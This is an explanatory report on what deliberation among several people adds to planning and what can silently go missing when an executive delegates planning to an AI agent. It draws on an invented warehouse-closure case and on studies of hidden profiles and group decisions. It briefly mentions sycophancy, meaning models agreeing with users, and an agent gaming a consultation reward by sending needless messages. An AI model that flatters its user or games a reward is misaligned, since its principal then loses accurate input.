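# What planning by many people contributes, and what can go missing when one executive delegates it to an AI agent

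## One executive, one agent, and the people who are not consulted

Planning in an organization means turning a goal into tasks and assigning people, dates and money to them. One person can do it alone, but several people usually plan anything large together. For example, an executive proposes something, a manager from another site objects, someone in finance has a number that nobody else had seen, and after a few meetings there is a plan. Here, "deliberation" means planning in which several people with different knowledge and interests exchange reasons before a decision.

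AI systems can now do much of this work for one person. A planning agent is an AI system that turns someone's goal into a plan and may also carry it out. Products that could do this are already reaching offices. In September 2026 OpenAI began to release "Dots", which *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes as always-on personal agents. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working toward its user's goals after the user has closed the chat. It asks its user for approval before taking sensitive actions. An executive with an agent like this can get a plan without calling a meeting. The question is whether anything valuable is lost without the meeting, and whether an agent could supply it some other way.

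### The warehouse

This report uses one invented case throughout. The operations chief of a distribution company asks a planning agent for a plan to close the company's North warehouse within 90 days and move its work to the South warehouse. The chief expects a gain of $4 million. The agent produces the plan, and nobody asks the foreman of the South dock, the night shift, the drivers or a large customer. Later sections change one feature of this case at a time, such as who holds a particular fact or who can say no.

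The chief is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts and to whom it answers. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different owners, defines the term similarly but also lets a team or a whole organization be a principal. If the company is the principal, the foreman is as much a part of it as the chief is. But someone has to type the request on the company's behalf. In this case the chief's words set the goal and the chief's approval ends the task, so "principal" will usually mean one executive.

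A stakeholder is anyone who affects the plan or whom the plan affects, and an absent stakeholder is one who takes no part in making it. In the warehouse case, the foreman, the night shift, the drivers and the customer are all absent. The first three are also implementers, meaning they would carry out a plan that someone else chose. The customer would not carry out the plan and does not work for the chief, but the plan affects it because its goods would leave from a different building. A foreman who works down the corridor from the chief is still absent if nobody consults him or her.

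Executives made plans alone long before they had agents, so using an agent reduces consultation only if the executive would otherwise have consulted someone. The case therefore assumes that, without the agent, the chief would have discussed the closure with these people or with someone who speaks for them.

### One principal or several

Qian and colleagues call a working session single-principal if every agent in it answers to the same principal, whether directly or through another agent. A session is multi-principal if it includes agents of at least two independent principals, neither of whom has authority over the other's agent. An executive who runs twenty agents therefore still has a single-principal system. A single principal can settle any conflict by deciding it, whereas several principals need an agreement, a rule they fixed beforehand, or an arbiter they all accept.

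Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, put a similar contrast into mathematical form, for one agent that several people share. In the single-principal version every possible action *a* has a utility *u(a)*, a number for how good it is by the principal's lights, and the agent picks the action with the highest number. In the other version each of *N* people has a utility of their own, and the agent picks the action that maximizes

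w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

among the actions that the rules on authority and confidentiality allow. Each *w* is a weight for how much that person's utility counts.

Suppose the action is a version of the warehouse plan. Under the first formula, the foreman's overtime can still matter, but only through *u*, because it costs money or because the chief would mind it. Under the second, the overtime would have its own term, and somebody would have to choose its weight. Both that choice and the tests that Yang and colleagues ran on agents serving several users concern whose preferences count.

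People who have no term in the formula are not necessarily ignored. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI model Claude should behave, distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions it should heed and for whom it acts, from people whose interests it should only give weight to. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation." Anthropic lists three types of principal: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users. The chief's agent may therefore have more than one principal. The developer and the operator set limits on what the agent will do for the chief, but they do not represent the South dock.

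### How assistants came to have one user

The one-user design comes from the chat format. Older conversational systems were built for one person talking to one machine, and assistants based on large language models kept that arrangement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, gives every message a role that identifies its source: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. End users share a single role, which also serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model." When several colleagues write to an assistant at once, the interfaces that Yang and colleagues studied combine their contributions into one user message, with a name before each. The model can read the names, but the format doesn't give the foreman a separate role or mark the foreman's standing as different from the chief's.

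Roles also carry authority. In the October 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users' and by default gives no authority to quoted documents or tool outputs. Suppose the agent searches the chief's mail and finds a message in which the foreman asks for a later closing date. Under these rules the agent may use the message as information, and a good agent would, but it doesn't have to grant the request. This rule is sound because without it, anyone who could email the chief could steer the chief's agent.

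OpenAI asks the assistant to consider the plausible goals and preferences of third parties when it interprets a request, but forbids it to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. In OpenAI's example, when a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own initiative. In the warehouse, the chief can likewise tell the agent to write to the foreman. Otherwise, the agent only reasons about what the foreman might want.

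Training reinforces the pattern. A developer first shows the model sample conversations, from which it learns to produce a response to a single context. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People compare answers, a second model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and further training adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well. Many people may do the comparing, but as Yang and colleagues point out, this method typically reduces their preferences to one number. If a plan would please the chief and dismay the drivers, its score doesn't show that they disagree.

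The assistant's memory and permissions are tied to one person's account, so it remembers that person's history, opens that person's files and acts with that person's access rights. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this organization of information and authority around a primary user the "single-user assumption". They say its signs include a single owner of memory, resources and authority, or a single set of preferences and a single objective for the task.

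Their paper is a scoping review, a survey that maps what researchers have studied without pooling the results into one estimate. They searched for work from January 2022 to September 2026 in which an assistant of this type involved other people and a risk followed. From 3,470 records, plus a few found by other routes, they kept 58 studies, 53 of them from 2025 or 2026. They extracted 118 distinct risks, and the largest group, 31, arose in companies and other organizations. The studies produced their own evidence for 94 of the risks and relied on argument for the other 24.

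Chen and colleagues warn that these counts describe a literature and do not estimate how often anything goes wrong in use. The review included only studies that reported a risk, so it cannot show how often a one-user assistant serves other people well. It also relies heavily on Yang and colleagues for the technical origins of the assumption, so the two papers are not independent evidence on that point.

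The range of people in those studies is more useful for the warehouse case. Chen and colleagues made 123 entries for the additional people. In 100 of them, the person used the assistant, shared the systems behind it, or dealt with its user through messages or actions that it handled. Only 23 concerned outsiders: people whose details were in someone else's files, people within range of a microphone or camera, and people exposed to what an assistant did without operating it. A foreman who finds a new schedule on the wall is in this last group, whereas research on assistants and third parties has mostly looked at people who at least got a message.

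Developers have begun to move beyond the one-user design, though not every attempt has lasted. In November 2025, OpenAI announced a pilot that let friends or coworkers plan and make decisions in a shared conversation with the model (*Introducing group chats in ChatGPT*, 2025). It opened the feature to all logged-in users on its main consumer plans within days, then began to wind it down on July 9, 2026. In *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it wanted to simplify the product but still wanted ChatGPT to become more collaborative. By then, it had also introduced agents that a whole team shares, under permissions and controls that the organization sets (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). In September, it introduced Space, a shared workspace where several people and the AI can edit the same documents, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace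 the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*.

So the technology doesn't require the chief to work alone with an agent. The chief could already share the closure plan with the foreman in a document they can both edit. But shared editing doesn't determine whom the agent answers to when the two want different things, and only people whom someone invites can take part.

### What a planning agent does, step by step

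In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) propose a "Manager Agent" that takes a goal from a person and runs the whole project with a team of human and AI workers. The person keeps control of the objectives and monitors progress, while the agent handles the moment-to-moment management.

The agent first breaks the goal into a task graph, a diagram in which each point is a task and each arrow shows that one task must wait for another. For the warehouse, "install racking at South" would have an arrow to "move the stock", while "give notice on the North lease" might depend on no other task and start at once. The agent then assigns each task to a worker based on skills, availability and cost. It monitors the work as it proceeds, and can open a task's logs and outputs, read messages about the task and look for bottlenecks. When something falls behind, it revises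 the graph by adding or removing tasks, changing their order or reassigning people. Throughout, it reports to the person who set the goal.

Masters and colleagues use "stakeholder" to mean that person, the principal, which is almost the reverse of how this report uses the word. The agent tries to maximize a reward based on this one person's preferences about things such as cost, speed and quality, with penalties for breaking constraints. Workers in the model have their own rewards, to allow for people who put their own tasks ahead of the project. The agent can message workers to give guidance, ask for updates or warn of a change in priorities.

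In this scheme, the South foreman would be represented as a worker with a list of skills, a calendar and a cost rate. The large customer would not be represented unless someone wrote its needs into the goal or the constraints. Masters and colleagues discuss the danger that a worker takes the blame for a failure of the system, and they propose building formal standards for the fair allocation of work into the agent's objective. Those standards would protect workers from an unfair share of the tasks but would not give them a part in deciding what the tasks are for.

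They also tested the idea on 20 simulated projects, using agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 model. An agent that handed out every task at the start scored 0.50 for reaching the goal and 0.48 for keeping to the constraints. One that reasoned before each action scored 0.31 and 0.59. The scores are from 2025, and the Dots of September 2026 run on a later generation of models. The description of the job is less dated, because a chief who asks for a closure plan today is asking for much the same sequence of steps.

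### Five functions of deliberation

If the chief had discussed the closure with the foreman, the night shift, the drivers and the customer, the discussion might have done five things besides produce a plan. The evidence on how reliably meetings do each of these things varies a good deal from one to the next.

In the talk, people might have pooled information, combining facts they held separately that only together point to the best option. The talk might also have brought out tacit constraints, which are unwritten limits on what plans would work that the person who knows them may not think to mention. Someone might have dissented while the chief could still change the proposal. Those who would have to carry out the plan might have come away with buy-in, a willingness to work for it that goes beyond compliance. And the people whose labor or business the plan depends on might have refused,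 or let the chief see that they could.

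## The argument that these functions disappear unnoticed

An executive who asks an agent for a plan instead of calling a meeting may lose some of these five things. The further claim, that the executive won't notice, rests on four premises:

1. Planning together does things besides producing a plan.
2. The executive asks the agent for a plan and judges the agent on that plan.
3. What is missing does not show in the plan.
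4. Nobody else has both the knowledge and the occasion to point it out in time.

If all four premises are true of the warehouse closure, the operations chief can read and approve a well-made plan with no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The argument fails if any of them is false. For example, the agent might consult the South foreman before it drafts anything, the plan might list what the agent couldn't find out, or a manager might warn the chief before the company gives notice on the North lease.

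### What counts as silent dropping

When planning is delegated, a function disappears unnoticed if deliberation would have performed it, the agent does not, and the omission can't be seen in the plan. Suppose two of South's loading bays are too short for the long trailers that North uses. The foreman knows this and would have said so in a meeting. The agent's plan looks complete, but it sends the long trailers to South from day 30.

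A deliberate decision not to consult is different. The chief may choose not to consult the foreman because news of the closure would otherwise reach the staff before the lawyers have cleared the announcement. The plan will contain the same mistake about the trailers, but the chief knew secrecy carried a risk and accepted it.

A vague instruction is also a different problem. If the chief wants the large customer's deliveries to continue without a break but forgets to say so, the agent may schedule a week's interruption. A better description of the goal would have fixed the plan, because the chief knew the missing requirement, but it could not have supplied the length of the loading bays, which the chief never knew.

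The chief can also see some side effects at once. If the plan shows 600 hours of overtime at South, they can decide whether to pay for it.

One of these cases can gradually become another. A chief who once had a good reason to skip consultation may skip it out of habit for the next ten plans, without thinking about it.

### Meta's "CEO agent"

Julio Ottino, an engineer, and Brian Uzzi, a management scholar, both at Northwestern University, made the strongest recent case for this worry in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* (2026). They distinguish coordination friction, which comes from the mechanics of working together, such as scheduling, documentation and approvals, from cognitive friction, which arises when people read the same evidence differently, remember inconvenient facts or ask questions that others would rather avoid. Ottino and Uzzi are glad to see AI reduce coordination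 friction, but they fear that cognitive friction will disappear too.

Ottino and Uzzi's example is Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, who has been using what the company calls a "CEO agent" to get answers that once passed through several layers of staff. Each person in those layers added an interpretation, and one of them might have mentioned that the company had tried the same thing three years earlier. An agent can gather the information and combine it into a coherent answer much faster, but it also learns from its user's earlier questions and assumptions. Ottino and Uzzi think it may therefore give executives their own views back in a more persuasive form.

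The public evidence about this agent is thin. The Wall Street Journal first reported on it on March 22, 2026, citing one unnamed source, according to PYMNTS's *Meta's Zuckerberg Creating a CEO Agent to Help With His Job*. Two days later, Zillman (2026), in *What Mark Zuckerberg's AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example*, wrote that the tool was still in development and that details were scarce. These accounts describe an agent that finds information, which is less than planning. They don't identify any objection that Zuckerberg missed because he asked the agent instead of his staff, so the case illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

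Delegating planning to an agent could even make some problems easier for the chief to notice. As Ottino and Uzzi acknowledge, staff filter information before it reaches the top of an organization. An agent that reads the warehouse's own records might show the chief a problem that two managers had played down.

The two kinds of friction are also harder to separate in practice than on paper. Finding an hour when the chief, the foreman and someone from finance are all free is coordination friction, but the foreman might mention the loading bays during that hour. A company that drops the meeting to avoid scheduling it also loses that chance to hear about them.

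For individual users, Ottino and Uzzi recommend an AI that works as a sparring partner, looking for contrary evidence and building the best case against the user's position. Such an AI could supply some of the missing disagreement. But it would not make the night shift willing to carry out the plan, and it could discover the short bays only if somebody had recorded them.

### Meetings that fail

Deliberation can perform all five functions, but a particular meeting may perform none. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that staff in many organizations learn to keep quiet about problems. Managers who fear criticism, or who believe management knows best, tend to centralize decisions and give staff few ways to report upward. Employees then come to share the belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous.

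That paper offered a theory but no data. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. That figure includes people who usually speak up but held back once. But in her 2014 and 2023 reviews of later research, Morrison still treated the same two reasons for silence as central: people expect that speaking up will achieve nothing or will hurt them.

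If the South foreman would have sat through the meeting without mentioning the loading bays, the chief loses nothing by using the agent. The meeting might even be worse, because the chief would leave it believing that the foreman had no objection. With the agent, he would at least know that nobody had asked the foreman.

Groupthink is a more famous reason to distrust meetings, but the evidence for it is weaker. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea in 1972 to explain disasters such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He proposed that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller's 1993 review found that much of the support came from retrospective studies of fiascos, and that experiments had confirmed only parts of the theory. In one early experiment, published by Matie Flowers in 1977,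 groups proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts when their leader encouraged discussion, but the closeness of the group made no difference. On this evidence, the chief should worry less about whether the managers are friends than about announcing a preferred plan at the start of the meeting.

Meetings also take time. Senior executives at Procter & Gamble, which took part in an experiment described below, told researchers that it was hard even to get the research and commercial staff into the same meeting. If the closure saves money every week, three weeks of discussion cost three weeks of savings, and a chief could reasonably decide that this is too much.

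An executive therefore has the most to lose by switching to an agent when staff speak freely in the meetings it replaces, and little to lose when they stopped speaking up long ago.

### Forecasting a share price with colleagues or with ChatGPT

Two experiments have directly compared working with colleagues and working with AI, and they seem to support opposite conclusions. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes one in which nearly 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the share price of the chip company Nvidia and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the question in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

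Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that people who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' had become more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, and the peer groups became less likely to.

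The result on accuracy is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because all of them forecast the price of the same share on the same date. One group had raised its forecasts and the other had lowered them, so one was likely to look more accurate whatever the price did. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the same revisions could have made ChatGPT look like the better adviser. The changes in optimism and in the use of decimals don't have this problem, since they don't depend on what the price did next.

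The task may also have put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models predict that recent trends in share prices will continue, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic. Nvidia's price had risen steeply, and the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no current market data. The executives who used it may have done worse because it was a poor forecaster of share prices, not because they lacked colleagues. A third group that reconsidered their forecasts alone would have helped to separate these explanations.

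Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons why the peer groups did better, including a wish not to look naive in front of others. If that wish played a part, the groups supplied something like dissent, but the researchers measured forecasts, not disagreement. They also gave no participant private information to contribute, so the experiment provides little evidence about pooling information. Nobody had to act on a forecast, so the experiment didn't test tacit constraints, buy-in or refusal.

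### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a result much more favorable to AI. Between May and July 2024, employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day online developing proposals for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or whether the writers had used AI.

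The later journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 people and 550 proposals. It measures quality differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores varied among people working alone without AI.

| How people worked | Quality, compared with working alone without AI | Chance that a proposal ranked in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | (baseline) | 5.8% |
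| In a pair, without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| In a pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague barely changed the average for someone who already had AI, though it may have made an outstanding proposal more likely. In the last column, only the pairs with AI differed from the baseline by more than chance could easily explain.

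Dell'Acqua and colleagues used these figures to estimate how much of the AI's benefit came from replacing a colleague. AI improved the work of people on their own by 0.37, but that of pairs by only about 0.15 (0.39 minus 0.24). They reasoned that the 0.15, about 40% of the benefit to people working alone, reflects help that even a pair can use, and that the other 60% is help a human partner would otherwise have given. They call this split indicative, but it deserves more caution than that because the 0.15 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

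Among people who didn't regularly develop products, working with a colleague but without AI added almost nothing to quality (0.02), while working alone with AI added 0.32.

The experiment also lasted only one day, the partners were mostly strangers to each other, and they worked only on early ideas. Four Procter & Gamble employees co-wrote the 2025 version, and the company had also given money to the Harvard institute that took part.

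The result on pooling is real, but it covers only some kinds of knowledge. Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed a similar mix. The model could have learned a good deal about marketing and product chemistry from published text, but not the length of two loading bays at South.

The experts rated each proposal's feasibility, but nobody checked for tacit constraints by showing the proposals to the people who would have had to make or ship the products. The researchers did not measure dissent directly. People who used AI reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety, but they were describing how they felt about their own proposals. This doesn't measure buy-in, because nobody in the experiment was asked to carry out a plan that someone else chose.

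Neither experiment appears to have a published replication with a 2026 model. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) summarizes the nearest evidence, a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap Inc. The experiment compared ways of organizing people's use of AI, and treating AI as a thought partner produced gains mainly at the upper end of the quality range. Newer models would probably write better proposals than GPT-4 did, but they still can't use a fact that only the foreman knows unless they ask.

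### What a good plan can hide

The Procter & Gamble experiment comes close to measuring a function that disappears unnoticed. Before writing a full proposal, each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time. People with AI, alone or in pairs, chose theirs about 37% of the time. Picking at random would give 20%. The people with AI still finished with better proposals because their five ideas were better to begin with. A manager who saw only the finished proposals would have seen an improvement and no sign that people had become worse at choosing among their ideas.

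Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the human pairs' advantage small and can only suggest explanations for it. It may come from sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, or people may know an idea less well when an AI helped to write it. Some participants may not have used the AI for the choice at all. Choosing well also isn't one of the five functions, though dissent from a partner may help with it. But the result shows that a finished document can improve while something in the process that made it gets worse.

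A polished plan from an agent could make the loss of these functions harder to notice. Ottino and Uzzi write that "coherence can feel like intelligence." The two experiments give conflicting evidence on whether AI makes people overconfident. Executives who used ChatGPT gave more precise forecasts, but people at Procter & Gamble who used AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, even though their work was better on average.

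Reviewing the plan doesn't necessarily reveal what is missing. Dobra-Kiel (2026) argues in the World Economic Forum article *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* that people may keep the right to approve an AI's output while losing their part in framing the problem. Someone can test three options rigorously without asking whether they were the right three. The chief might compare three schedules for closing North without hearing from anyone who would have proposed keeping it open for the long trailers.

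The gap goes unnoticed partly because of how people write plans. The chief could require every plan to list whom the agent consulted, which facts it assumed and who could confirm them. A line such as "South dock capacity: taken from the 2023 floor plan, not confirmed with the foreman" would make the omission visible. But the agent can only list assumptions it has identified. If the floor plan doesn't mention the length of the bays, the agent may miss that length matters. Even then, a note that nobody at South had seen the plan would give the chief a reason to ask the people there.

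### Telling the agent to consult

The argument depends on the chief's habit of asking only for a plan, which the chief can change by adding one sentence, "Talk to the people at South before you finish this." The manager agent that Masters and colleagues proposed can already message workers, and OpenAI's rules allow an assistant to contact other people when its user tells it to. A developer could also make consultation the default, for example with a rule that the agent can't submit a closure plan until someone at each site has answered its questions. Such a rule would be one of what MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* calls "speed bumps", which an organization deliberately adds to its work with AI to make people pause and think.

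Training is harder to change. Raters who see only the finished plan can't reward an agent for asking the foreman a good question unless the answer visibly improved the plan, and they may mark the agent down for taking longer. Developers could instead score plans by their results, but a warehouse closure takes months and many other things affect how it goes. They could also reward consultation directly, though an agent might then learn to send unnecessary messages.

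The instruction also has to cover the right people. "Talk to the people at South" would probably lead the agent to the foreman, but might not lead it to the drivers, who work out of both buildings. The existing safeguards don't solve this. OpenAI's Dots ask their user to approve sensitive actions, but here the user is the chief, the one person already involved.

Delegation may also make consultation easier. If the agent drafts the plan in an hour instead of three weeks, the chief could spend some of the saved time showing the draft to the foreman and the drivers. Dobra-Kiel doubts that organizations will use the time this way. She argues that producing a plausible account of a problem takes almost no work with AI, but checking it takes as much as before, so further discussion starts to look like delay. Neither experiment tested this, since both fixed in advance whom each participant could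 talk to.

### Objections that arrive late

Before the chief announces the plan, the people who could correct it don't know that it exists. The chief could ask about the loading bays but doesn't know that they matter, and the foreman who knows about the bays hasn't heard of the plan. After the announcement, the foreman sees the new schedule, notices the long trailers and calls the chief.

The argument therefore can't be that the losses stay hidden forever. Reuters (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* that Meta executives drew up a plan in January 2026, called Project OT, to hand much of the company's work to AI. By May, when they dropped a second round of job cuts, employees were in open revolt and internal data showed disappointing productivity, according to the same article.

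An objection can come too late if the company has already acted. In the warehouse plan, giving notice on the North lease doesn't depend on any other task, so an agent trying to finish within 90 days might schedule it for day 1. If the chief posts the new schedule on day 10, the foreman's call comes nine days after the company gave up the building with the longer bays. The agent could just as easily announce the plan first and give notice two weeks later. That would take longer, but the company could still keep the lease while people read the plan.

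That would help only with objections people are willing to make. The foreman may conclude from the announcement that the chief has already decided and doesn't want to hear about problems, and Morrison and Milliken expect employees to stay quiet in that situation. Even if the foreman does call and the chief changes the plan to correct the mistake about the bays, the foreman still had no say before the chief chose to close North.

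## Pooling what different people know

When the foreman calls about the short loading bays, one fact from one person is enough to show that the plan has a mistake. Pooling is harder when the case against a plan consists of several smaller facts that different people know, because no single fact would change anyone's mind. Psychologists call an extreme form of this a hidden profile. Some of the facts are shared, meaning everyone in the group knows them before the discussion starts, and the rest are unshared, meaning only one member knows each. The shared facts favor one option, but all the facts together favor another. No member can identify the better option alone or tell which of their own facts the others don't know.

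### Which warehouse to close

Suppose the operations chief hasn't yet decided whether to close North or South and asks three managers to discuss it. All three know four facts that favor closing North: its rent is higher, its roof is older, its yard is smaller and its lease ends sooner. Six facts favor closing South, but each manager knows only two of them. The manager of South knows that two of its bays are too short for the long trailers and that its floor can't carry taller racks. The transport manager knows that roadworks will block South's entrance for much of next year and that most of the drivers live near North. The sales manager knows that the large customer is about to move next door to North and that a smaller one would leave if it had to collect from South.

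If every fact counts equally, the managers see this:

| Who is judging | Facts for closing North | Facts for closing South | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each manager alone | 4 | 2 | Close North |
| All three, with their facts pooled | 4 | 6 | Close South |

All three managers would vote to close North, and they would each say the same if the chief asked them privately. More opinions wouldn't help, because each manager would be relying on the same four facts and only two of the other six.

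Changing the result also takes a lot of discussion. A manager who starts with two facts for closing South and four for the alternative must hear three more before the case for closing South is stronger. If one manager mentions nothing, the other two can reach only a four-four tie. All three will see a majority for closing South only if the discussion brings out at least five of the six unshared facts.

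Equal weights are a simplification, since losing a customer might matter more than the roof, the rent and the yard together. But if one unshared fact were that important, the manager who knew it would probably have opposed closing North from the start, and the profile would not be hidden.

### Students choosing a president

The experiment that began this research had almost the same structure. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to pick the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. In some groups, every student read everything. In the others, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Each student got a different two, so the group together still had all the information.

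When all the students had read all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose candidate A. Only 18% of the 38 groups with unshared facts did, although the researchers had told all the students that others in their group might have different information. Discussion made matters slightly worse. In the groups whose facts were arranged to make candidate B the common favorite, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. Students in the groups with unshared facts also came away remembering more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read at the start.

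In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies from 25 years of research. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024). *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same analysis, the quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the proportion of unshared facts it mentioned, but only 0.25 with the share of discussion it spent on them (1 would be a perfect correlation). Mentioning a fact at all seems to matter more than dwelling on it. But a correlation can't show that drawing out more facts would have improved the decisions, since well-run groups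 may be better both at sharing facts and at making decisions.

These figures come from experiments that researchers designed to mislead the groups, so the chief can't use them to estimate how often a real decision is a hidden profile. If each manager's partial knowledge points to the right warehouse, the company loses nothing when the managers fail to pool it.

Most of the groups were also made up of strangers, so they may look worse than a management team would. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave three-person groups clues to a crime. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best, but when critical clues were not given to everyone, groups that included people who knew each other did best.

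### Why groups repeat what everyone knows

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each manager has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, independently of the others. An unshared fact then has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that *n* people know comes up unless all *n* leave it out, which gives it a chance of 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or about 66% for three managers. On average, the three managers would mention 2.6 of the four shared facts for closing North and 1.8 of the six unshared facts for closing South. With six people in the room, the chance for a fact they all know would rise to 88%, while the chance for an unshared fact would stay at 30%, so a bigger meeting can seem better informed without being any more likely to bring out a fact that only one person knows.

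Preferences add to the problem. Stasser and Titus argued that people more easily remember facts that support the option they already favor, and that a group expects its members to argue for their own choice. All three managers arrive in favor of closing North, so each has a reason to leave out the two facts that only he or she knows. Listeners also encourage this. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated a discussion partner more highly when the partner mentioned facts that supported what the raters already preferred.

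The order of discussion makes a large difference. In another experiment they describe, 40% of groups solved a hidden profile when they had to exchange facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they stated their preferences first. The chief could simply ask the managers what they know about each building before asking which one to close. Nicholson and colleagues also had groups imagine that their decision had failed and explain why, and found that this improved both the exchange of information and the decision. Honest disagreement between members can also help, for reasons covered in the discussion of dissent.

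But a group can hear a fact and still give it too little weight. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people partial information about job candidates, then a written discussion containing all the information. People still hardly ever found the best candidate. Later researchers estimated that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if they exchanged every fact.

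Repetition has a similar effect, even without a group. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played people a recording that described four applicants for a room in a shared apartment. One applicant had six good points and two bad ones, and another had three of each. Listeners who heard every point once rated them 60 and 46 out of 100. When the recording repeated the weaker applicant's good points more often, the ratings were 55 and 56. Warning listeners to ignore repetitions did not help, and they rated the two applicants 55 and 60. If all three managers bring up North's rent, the chief may likewise overestimate how much the rent matters.

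### One agent and the company's records

A planning agent doesn't need anyone to mention a fact it can read. If the floor plans, the roadworks notice and the sales manager's notes are all in files it can open, it can combine the six facts without a meeting.

Some evidence suggests that an AI agent given all the facts would choose better than people who have to pool them by discussion. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave three hidden-profile tasks to people and to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. People who had to pool their facts by discussion chose correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the outset and 73.3% for GPT-4.1 with all the facts. The model's advantage over the discussion groups therefore came largely from not having to pool facts by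 discussion. Three tasks are too few to show how much better a model is than people at weighing evidence.

The advantage disappears if the facts are only in people's heads. Each unshared fact had a 30% chance of coming up in the meeting, but the agent has no chance of learning it unless it asks. Facts that everyone knows are probably also more likely to be on file than facts that only one person knows. An agent that found only the four shared facts would see four reasons to close North and none to close South. That is a more one-sided case than any of the managers had, so the agent might well write a more confident plan.

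Even facts on file may be inaccessible, because an agent with the chief's access rights can't open the transport manager's private notes. Some facts are also repeated more often than others in files, much as they are in conversation. The rent may appear in forty emails and the short bays in one. The experiments by Fiedler and colleagues tested people, so they don't show whether a language model would make the same mistake.

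If the agent asked the managers which warehouse to close, it would get three votes for North. It would have a better chance of learning what only one manager knows if it asked each of them, "What do you know about each building that the others may not?" It would still miss whatever they can't readily put into words.

### Agents that confer with each other

Each of the three managers might have an agent with access to that manager's files, and the chief could leave the agents to discuss the closure. Li and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of language models. The groups usually had four agents, and each agent received the shared facts and some facts of its own. They exchanged messages over several rounds and then chose. Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared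 with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

How Li and colleagues made the tasks partly explains why single agents scored so high. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when some were missing. But they didn't select tasks by how well the agents did after talking, so the selection alone can't explain the poor results of discussion.

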